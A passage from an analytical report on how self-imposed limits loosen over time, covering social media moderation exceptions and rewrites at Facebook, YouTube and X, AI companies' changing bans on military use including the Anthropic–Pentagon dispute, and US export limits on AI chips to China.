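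Barkett and colleagues see four similar conditions at AI companies: pressure to release products, confidence based on earlier releases that went well, structural secrecy and weak outside oversight. They concede that this does not show normalisation is happening there, since "consistency is not proof". Companies that revise their safety policies may be learning, and many of their staff know about these risks, probably more than NASA's did. They propose checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or rivals' moves, which would suggest normalisation. The two will be hard to tell apart when a rival's launch also reveals something about safety.

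Vaughan's evidence is the most comparable to the cases in arms control and AI policy, because she studied an organisation loosening its own safety limits. The laboratory results are less comparable. Someone judging pennies works alone and cannot look back at the first picture, whereas a government has lawyers, rivals and auditors, and anyone can compare a published policy with its first version. AI agents do not answer to voters or shareholders, so their copying does not show how a company's board behaves, though it matters directly to companies that use such agents in teams.

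People also noticed most of the earlier loosening. GAO reviewed successive increases in the computer export limit and criticised the reasons for them, and senators fought the new reading of the ABM Treaty for years. Volokh's mechanisms of cost and political power seem to explain the changes to the computer limit better than any theory of inattention, because a large industry wanted to sell the machines and officials could no longer keep track of them cheaply.

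## Social media content rules, 2015 to 2026

Social media companies write, enforce and revise their own rules about what users may post. They also give moderators longer instructions that the public rarely sees, so a rule can loosen while its published text stays the same. Most of the evidence concerns Facebook, because of leaks, a public log of changes and an oversight body that the company set up.

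### Newsworthy posts and politicians

In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a call on Facebook to bar Muslims from the United States. Some employees thought the post broke the company's ban on hate speech, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided to leave it up. Facebook had no published exception for such a post.

In 2016, Facebook created an exception to its content rules because of a photograph. A Norwegian editor had posted the famous picture of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook deleted it, blocked the editor's account and then deleted a protest by Norway's prime minister (Fortune, 2016). Kaplan and Osofsky (2016), in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards*, announced that the company would allow more material that people found "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even if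 it broke the rules.

The newsworthiness exception corrected a real problem in the photograph's case, since the rule on child nudity was never meant to stop war journalism. Facebook could have fixed that problem with an exception for historical images, but it chose one that could apply to almost any rule. Columbia Journalism Review calls the logic circular, because the public's interest in a post could itself make the post newsworthy.

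In September 2019 Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, said the company would generally treat politicians' speech as newsworthy, except in paid advertisements or where the risk of harm outweighed the public interest. This reversed the default that applied to most users, so that moderators now needed a reason to remove a politician's post that broke the rules. Clegg argued that a private company should not referee political debate.

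Facebook dropped this presumption in June 2021, after criticism from the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company funds and whose rulings on individual posts it has promised to follow. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* gives yearly counts since then. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021.)

| Year to 1 June | Newsworthiness allowances | For politicians | Covering more than one post |
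|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | Not given |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 6 |

These numbers are tiny next to the roughly 100 million attempts a day the company was making to enforce its rules in 2022. They somewhat understate the exception's reach, since one allowance can cover a phrase that thousands of people use. But an exception that sounded almost unlimited in 2016 seems to have stayed narrow in practice. Facebook left up far more rule-breaking posts through another programme, which it had barely mentioned.

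### Cross-check

Under its cross-check programme, Facebook gave posts by listed accounts extra review before removing them. The company had told the Oversight Board that it affected only a "small number of decisions", but in September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen that showed otherwise. Cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to Fortune (2021).

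Some staff had objected years earlier. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes an internal review from 2019: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." The review also called the practice a breach of trust.

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes how the program worked by then. When software or a moderator flagged a listed account's post, the post stayed online and went to a regional team. If that team also found a violation, a more senior team reviewed it, and difficult cases could go on to lawyers, public policy staff and the company's leaders. A reviewer at any stage could clear the post, but only the senior team or someone above it could remove it.

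This took a long time. Meta gave the Board these figures:

| Posts by listed accounts | Time to a final decision |
|---|---|
| Average, all countries | More than 5 days |
| Average, United States | About 12 days |
| Average, Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest time in the queue | 222 days |

Most people who see a post see it soon after it goes up, so removing it a week later achieves little. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The posts stayed up for more than a day and, according to an internal review, were viewed 56 million times. The normal penalty was to disable the account, but Meta only removed the posts, and it later announced a streaming deal with him. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that, under the cross-check programme, posts that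 Meta would otherwise have taken down received billions of views.

Cross-check worked as a waiver that applied to each new post from a covered account, although Meta never described it that way. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) presents it as a way to prevent mistaken removals. The company's examples included journalists in war zones and people who repost abuse in order to condemn it.

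This argument had some merit. Over the previous year, reviewers had cleared between 30 and 90 per cent of the listed accounts' flagged posts, depending on the period. At the 90 per cent rate, cross-check saved ninety permitted posts from removal for every ten rule-breaking posts it left up longer. At the 30 per cent rate, it saved thirty for every seventy. Meta couldn't show the Board that these second reviews were more accurate than its ordinary decisions, because it apparently did not track that.

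The lists also matched Meta's business interests better than they matched the examples it gave. A company or creator could qualify by spending or earning enough on Meta's apps. The United States and Canada had 9 per cent of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42 per cent of the posts in this queue. Meta had a team to enrol government officials but no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders.

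The Board made 32 recommendations. In its published replies, Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, declined 5 and said it would assess one.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Stop running the programme with a backlog | Accepted |
| Do not delay all action on severe violations | Accepted; Meta said it already removed some of the worst material at once |
| Separate human rights cases from business ones | Accepted in part, "wherever possible" |
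| Publicly mark the accounts of politicians and business partners on the lists | Declined; Meta said that marking would make them targets |
| Publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained during the delay | Declined |

Meta sometimes used the label "in full" when it had committed to less than the Oversight Board recommended. It applied the label to a recommendation to give outside researchers access to data, but committed only to "evaluate possible solutions". The Board later reported that Meta had cleared the backlogs and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. The Board therefore improved how the exemptions worked, but outsiders still cannot see who holds one.

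### Violent speech and the war in Ukraine

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reuters reported, citing internal emails, that Meta was temporarily letting users in Ukraine and several other countries call for violence against Russian soldiers. Posts such as "death to the Russian invaders" were allowed, but credible threats against Russian civilians remained banned. In a few countries, moderators were also told to leave up calls for the deaths of the Russian and Belarusian presidents, unless the posts looked like real plans.

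Clegg replied that the ordinary rules would have forced Meta to delete posts by Ukrainians expressing fury at an invading army. Within days he limited the allowance to users in Ukraine and ruled out calls to kill a head of state. Russia blocked Instagram, and a Moscow court declared Meta's activities extremist. Meta asked the Oversight Board for guidance on moderating posts about the war, then withdrew the request in May, citing security concerns.

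This exception was better than the one for newsworthiness because Meta tied it to one war and one army, and because a rule against incitement makes little sense for people whose country is under attack. However, moderators had the instructions before the public knew of them. The first version went well beyond what Clegg later defended, and Meta narrowed it only after the leak.

### The hateful-conduct rewrite of January 2025

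On 7 January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, cut back automated enforcement and rewrote its hate speech policy, which it renamed "hateful conduct". The policy protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and gender identity. This comparison uses the old and new wording in the change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct*.

| Type of post | Before | After |
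|---|---|---|
| Slurs, Holocaust denial, comparing people to insects | Banned | Banned |
| Calling women property, or a transgender person "it" | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Comparing Black people to farm equipment | Banned | Banned, under another heading |
| Denying that a group exists or should exist | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Calling a group mentally ill | Banned | Banned, except on the basis of gender or sexual orientation |
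| Calling one group better than another | Banned | Banned for unsupported claims about inherent intelligence |
| "I hate" or "I don't like" a group | Banned | Example deleted |
| Calling a group thieves | Banned, in the more serious tier | Banned, in the less serious tier |
| Arguing that a group should not hold certain jobs | Banned | Allowed for military, police and teaching jobs, on the basis of gender or, for religious reasons, sexual orientation |
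| Blaming a group for Covid-19 | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Calling for a group's imprisonment | Not mentioned | Banned |

The change in the row on thieves matters for migrants, although it looks like a reorganization. Meta moved accusations of ordinary crime to the lower tier, and only the more serious tier protects people on the basis of immigration status. The move therefore kept the ban for Muslims and women but dropped it for immigrants as such, which a search for deleted words would not reveal.

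Meta also removed a sentence saying hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence offline (Fortune, 2025). Meta's definition of a slur still contains much the same idea.

Deleting an example from the public rules may not change what moderators do, because, as The Independent points out, those rules only summarise a longer, mostly secret rulebook. But The Intercept (2025) obtained training material that confirmed much of the loosening, with sample posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". Meta's guidance was to allow one post that compared immigrants to excrement.

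Zuckerberg said that the old restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and he cited the recent elections as a cultural turning point. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what politicians say in Congress. Trump, who had just won the presidency, said that his past threats against Zuckerberg had "probably" led to the changes, according to CNN (2025).

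Meta announced the rewrite and published a marked-up text, so the revision as a whole was not silent, but the announcement was incomplete. A reader who knew only that Meta was relaxing rules on immigration and gender would not have expected it to drop "I hate" from the examples for every protected group, including religious and disabled people.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and for publishing no assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked the company to study the effects on gay, transgender and immigrant users, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. On 25 November 2026 the policy still contained the word and still allowed users to call people mentally ill on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation.

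### What happened to the posts

Meta reported in May 2025 that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half in one quarter. Bullying and violent images had become slightly more common, but the increases were much smaller than critics had feared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had warned that 97 per cent of enforcement in areas such as hate speech and incitement could stop.

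Meta's main measure of rule-breaking content, "prevalence", can fall because the company has redefined what breaks the rules. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. Suppose 4 in 10,000 views are of hateful posts, and Meta then permits posts that account for half of those views. Prevalence drops to 2 in 10,000 even if users see the same posts as before.

An outside count can avoid this by keeping one definition throughout. In June 2026, Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, described a new Center for Countering Digital Hate report that found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The centre had campaigned against the changes, and a comparison over time cannot separate the effects of the new rules from those of weaker enforcement or angrier politics. Meta denies that its changes were to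 blame for a rise in posts against Jews, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. An increase seems likely, but its size and causes are uncertain.

Pressure on Meta in 2026 came mainly from outside the company. The Oversight Board overruled Meta in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, finding that a deepfake should come down because it contained hate speech against refugees. Facebook and Instagram announced changes after the EU threatened a fine, according to dpa-AFX's *Änderungen bei Instagram und Facebook* (2026). Meta will make it easier to report illegal content, according to Euronews' *Meta упростит жалобы на незаконный контент в Facebook и Instagram* (2026). The EU's demand concerns posts that break the law, so Meta cannot avoid it by changing its own definition of hate.

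### When speech rules should loosen

Platforms remove a great deal of lawful and harmless speech. If Meta had been right 99 per cent of the time in 2022, it would still have made a million mistakes a day. The Oversight Board has reversed the removal of a breast cancer awareness post, an Indigenous artist's work about historic abuses and a newspaper's report on the Taliban. In early 2022, Meta re-reviewed posts that its software had selected partly because they seemed likely to be mistakes, and it cleared 70 to 80 per cent of them.

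Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Mistakes continued after the rewrite. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI was deleting people's accounts by mistake, and that another AI often handled their appeals.

Wrongful removals are a good reason to demand more evidence before removing a post, hire more reviewers and improve appeals, but a poor reason to change what the rule forbids. A moderator who deletes a cancer charity's photograph for nudity has misapplied the nudity rule, and permitting insults about mental illness does not help the charity. The digital rights group EFF first responded to Meta's announcement with this history of over-removal in mind. After reading the new rules, it admitted that it had been wrong to respond to what was "essentially a marketing video".

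Some of Meta's changes to the text are easier to defend than others. The old policy allowed calls to exclude people by gender only from health and support groups, so a user who supported a law on women's sports or prisons could break it. Legislatures were debating such laws, and a company with billions of users has good reason not to forbid one side of the argument. The new exception for sports, toilets and certain schools addresses that problem. The same defence is harder to make for letting users call women property, because no public debate clearly required it.

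### YouTube's change from a quarter to a half

YouTube has long left up some rule-breaking videos with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value. In June 2023, it openly loosened its rules, announcing that it would stop removing false claims about the 2020 US presidential election (Love, 2023, *YouTube does an about-face on election denial videos*).

Until December 2024, YouTube's moderators were to remove a "public interest" video if a quarter of it broke the rules. From 18 December, they could leave it up if no more than about half did. This raised the limit from 15 minutes to 30 for an hour-long video, and from 45 minutes to 90 for a three-hour podcast. Because the limit is a share of the video's length, the longest videos can contain the most offending material. The public learned of the change only in June 2025, from a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star as *YouTube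 loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

YouTube also applied the exception broadly. "Public interest" covered discussions of elections, race, gender, sexuality, abortion, immigration and censorship, among other subjects. Moderators who were unsure were to consult a superior instead of removing the video. The training material included three videos that YouTube had decided to leave up:

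- One wrongly claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube cited its news value and the fact that the speaker did not tell viewers to refuse vaccination.
- One used a slur about a transgender person, once in 43 minutes.
- One, from South Korea, lasted more than three hours. A commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine, and YouTube judged the risk low because such an execution was "not feasible".

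The last two would presumably have passed under the old limit of a quarter too, which suggests that the broad definition and the instruction to favour free expression mattered at least as much as the change in the limit.

A YouTube spokesperson said that the company regularly updates its guidance as public debate changes, and that its goal remained the same. It had removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first three months of 2025, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. YouTube was therefore still enforcing its rules, though nobody can tell whether it was removing a larger share of such videos without knowing how many people uploaded. Some exception was also sensible, because during the pandemic YouTube had taken down recordings of local council meetings over speakers' false medical claims. But the new guidance also covered commentators' podcasts, which are very different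 from council meetings.

### X's missing clause and the archives

In 2018 Twitter (now X) banned "targeted misgendering or deadnaming", meaning the deliberate use of the wrong gender or a former name to abuse a transgender person. In April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter removed the clause from its hateful-conduct policy without announcing the change. GLAAD, an American gay and transgender rights group, noticed about ten days later, and archived copies of the page showed roughly when the clause was removed.

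In early 2024 X added a weaker version of the clause to a different document, its harassment policy. Under this version X would make such posts less visible. It soon limited this to cases where local law required it, leaving the clause with little of its original force.

Comparisons like GLAAD's are possible only if someone saved the old text. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps copies of web pages at irregular intervals. Open Terms Archive, a public project, tracks companies' terms and rules and stores each new version, so anyone can see which lines changed. Researchers have since compared versions of AI companies' safety policies in a similar way.

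*Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) used the archive to list the effects of Meta's rewrite within about a day. The list included several changes Meta had not announced, such as the deletion of text about extra restrictions on paid content. But Schneider wrongly listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment as newly allowed, when Meta had moved that ban to another paragraph. He also reported that every mention of "offline violence" had been removed, but one remains in the definition of harmful stereotypes. Software can reliably find deleted lines, but someone has to read the whole document to know whether a rule has been removed.

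Companies can also dispute what an edit means. In early 2025 YouTube removed "gender identity and expression" from the list of protected groups on its hate speech page. After a journalist found the change in archived copies, YouTube called it a routine edit and said its enforcement had not changed. Archived copies cannot show whether that is true, because they include only what companies publish. For example, YouTube's move from a quarter to a half does not appear in them, because the company made that change entirely in its training material for moderators.

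## AI companies' bans on military use, 2018 to 2026

Google and OpenAI both published rules against certain military uses of their AI. They later rewrote those rules on public web pages, where reporters noticed the changes within days. Anthropic kept two narrower limits in its terms with the US military. In 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove them. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar it from federal work.

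| Company and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development"; no "military and warfare" | Do not "develop or use weapons" or injure others |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

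### Google's pledge

Google's pledge came out of a staff protest against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter opposing the work. In June 2018 Google told staff it would let the contract lapse, and days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue.

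The pledge allowed some military work. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and in 2022 Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract. The words "principal purpose" also left a loophole, much as "sole object" had in the 1899 gas declaration. Software that sorts drone footage arguably has some other main purpose, even if commanders use the results to choose targets.

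On 4 February 2025 two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, announced new AI principles. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Their post did not mention the most important change, which was the removal of the list of forbidden applications. The *Washington Post* and other outlets reported the removal the same day.

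That July the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained the contract papers through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that they commit the companies to building prototypes to "improve military advantage", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Under its old pledge, Google might have been able to justify some of this work by arguing that a general-purpose model is not obviously a weapon, but it had not needed that argument since February 2025.

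### OpenAI's rewrite

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on military use from its usage policy, which sets rules for its customers. It reworded the ban on developing weapons and extended it to using them. *The Intercept* noticed the changes two days later. The Washington Times (2024) wrongly reported that OpenAI had dropped the weapons ban too.

The old rule depended partly on who the customer was, which is easy to check, while the new one depends on what the customer does. Under the new rule, an army can clearly use ChatGPT for payroll, and it could argue that using it to plan an air campaign is allowed too.

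Even OpenAI's old ban was less firm than it looked. After an official at a Pentagon intelligence agency mentioned ChatGPT, The Intercept (2023) asked OpenAI about his remarks and the ban, and the company would not comment.

OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer and cited work with a Pentagon research agency on cybersecurity tools, which the old ban might have blocked. That is a fair reason to exempt cybersecurity, but it does not explain dropping the whole ban. By October 2024, OpenAI was pitching its products to the military and national security agencies (Lazzaro, 2024). In December it agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve defences against drones, and the $200 million Pentagon award followed in mid-2025.

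### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under looser terms than other customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The defence department accepted both bans for about two years, and in that time gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

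In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

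Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. On 26 February Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. (In the same week Anthropic gave up a different bright line, its promise to pause unilaterally.)

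The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would require an officer to ask a company for a waiver in the middle of an operation.

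Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department before the deadline that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### What the refusal cost

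On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He issued his formal designation of the company on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It avoided some of that loss because, on 26 March, a judge suspended the measures challenged in her court. The refusal also attracted users, who pushed the Claude app to number one in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder.

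Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
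| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

The rulings are compatible on the definitions, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on motive, and the record has evidence for both views. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public statement, which supports the appeals court's view. But Michael complained in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and his friendly email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

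The California court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The appeals court replied that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the exclusion stands. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Other parts of the government kept talking to Anthropic, and the National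 Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using its Mythos model that spring, according to news reports cited in the California case.

### OpenAI's terms and the word "lawful"

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language OpenAI published lets the department use its AI "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits that follow refer to existing law.

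| Use | Anthropic's terms | "All lawful uses" alone | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon that law and Pentagon policy permit | Forbidden, if lethal | Allowed | Not forbidden by the wording |
| Bulk tracking of Americans with data bought from brokers | Forbidden | Allowed where the law allows it | Forbidden if deliberate, since 2 March |
| Collecting Americans' data as a by-product of foreign intelligence | Forbidden if it amounts to mass surveillance | Allowed where the law allows it | Mostly left to existing law |

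The limit in the first row depends heavily on what "lawful" means. OpenAI's contract forbids the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The policy it cites, Directive 3000.09, permits such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, but OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes these rules as they stand today. The published extracts give a date for the directive but not for "Department policy" or "applicable law", so whether later changes would apply may depend on clauses that OpenAI has not released.

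OpenAI argues that its technical controls matter more than the deal's wording. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters on them and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It says an autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the deal does not provide. These controls are a real advantage over Anthropic, which could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. However, a drone with a data link might not need the model on board.

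OpenAI strengthened the contract's wording on surveillance after criticism. The 2 March addition covers commercially acquired data, which American agencies have often bought without a warrant, so the contract seems to forbid something that the law may allow. But the addition forbids only "intentional" surveillance of Americans, and a former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this word was "the get out of jail free card". OpenAI also said that the NSA and similar agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained any such provision, though he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

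In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document describing special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this. The agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

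### A contract against a web page

Google and OpenAI could loosen their rules by editing a web page. The Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to loosen the terms of their contract, and the resulting dispute became public. This is some evidence that a contract holds better than a company's own policy, but a contract protects a limit only while at least one side wants to keep it. Anthropic could have agreed to an amendment removing the limits, which outsiders would have seen much later, if at all. It had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions on military use, and the last two survived because it was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

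It probably helped that Anthropic's two limits were narrow. The company could give a specific reason for each, while a company defending a ban on everything "military" would have to explain why it refused to help with soldiers' medical records. Still, neither limit was a perfectly bright line. People can disagree, for example, about how many Americans must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

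After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and by May it had signed classified-network deals with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would now have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract may be worse off than one that never asked for the limit.

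### Who decides what is safe enough

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies had already weakened the meaning of "safety", which is more basic than their usage policies. Engineers who build nuclear plants or weapons use the word to mean that a system does not harm its surroundings, and they measure safety against a level of risk set in advance. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. On this view, engineers in a democracy estimate the risk, and elected officials and regulators decide how much to accept.

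AI companies often use "safety" to mean something other than a low failure rate, such as how well a model follows human intentions. They have also borrowed terms like "safety case" and "red-teaming" for less demanding exercises. A company can then describe a model as safety-tested even though nobody has shown that it fails rarely enough for use in a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", and they think talk of an arms race with China has helped to excuse it.

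The paper makes a good case that the vocabulary has shifted. It is harder to show that a threshold fell because, as the paper acknowledges, no government had agreed on one for AI. The companies' tests would lower the bar if the military accepted them in place of its own engineering standards. OpenAI's 2024 rewrite fits the argument fairly well, since it replaced an explicit ban on military use with a general rule about harm, whereas Google simply deleted its list of prohibited uses.

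When Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons, it used "safe" in something like the engineers' sense, because its concern was how often Claude would make mistakes. Khlaaf does not want companies making that judgement, however, and told *The Intercept* that such decisions are "ultimately state obligations". The Pentagon would agree that suppliers should not decide, but it wanted no limits beyond the law, whereas Khlaaf wants the risks assessed independently.

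The companies' case for military work starts from the same respect for elected government. OpenAI argues that democracies' armed forces need strong AI because their adversaries are adopting it, and that AI companies should work closely with the democratic process. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a military cannot plan properly if a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and objected only where he thought AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

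The fact that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive is a strong argument against companies vetoing particular military operations. It is weaker against limits that the company and the government agree on in advance, because the government can still buy elsewhere. It also does little to explain why Google dropped its promise on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms.

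## US limits on AI chip exports to China, 2022 to 2026

In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed a limit on selling AI chips to China. AI chips are processors built to do the huge number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. Most of the disputed ones come from the American company Nvidia. The government first limited exports of AI chips to China in October 2022 and closed a gap in the rule a year later. Since 2025 it has changed course several times, first on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limit and then on a much more powerful one.

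### Two conditions and the A800

The 2022 rule required exporters to get a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its computing performance, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to have a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) to and from other chips. Officials were to review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

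The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly pass results to each other, and slow links leave the processors idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that fell short on either.

Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule covered it. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but a data rate of 400 GB/s. It then reduced the data rate of its newer H100 to make the H800, which was legal even though it scored more than three times the performance limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could evidently work around the lower data rate.

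### The repair of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test with a simpler one that dropped the data rate. The new test used a chip's "total processing performance" score and its "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the main control covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and any chip scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.

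The score is 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length). The 2 is there because each step is a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers' advertised figures already count both, so the score is also the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Using shorter numbers does not exempt a chip from the limits. The H200 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a score of 15,832.

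Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 trillion operations for the H200 at 16 bits as well, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The rule excludes this shortcut, so the correct figure is half as large. The H20's figure in the table comes from specifications reported in the press.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | Side of the 4,800 line | Data rate (GB/s) | Covered by 2022 text | Covered by 2023 text |
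|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Above | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | Above | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Above | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Below | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | Above | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The density test was meant to stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the 826-square-millimetre A100 into three equal parts, each would have scored 1,664 with a density of about 6, and the rule would still have covered them.

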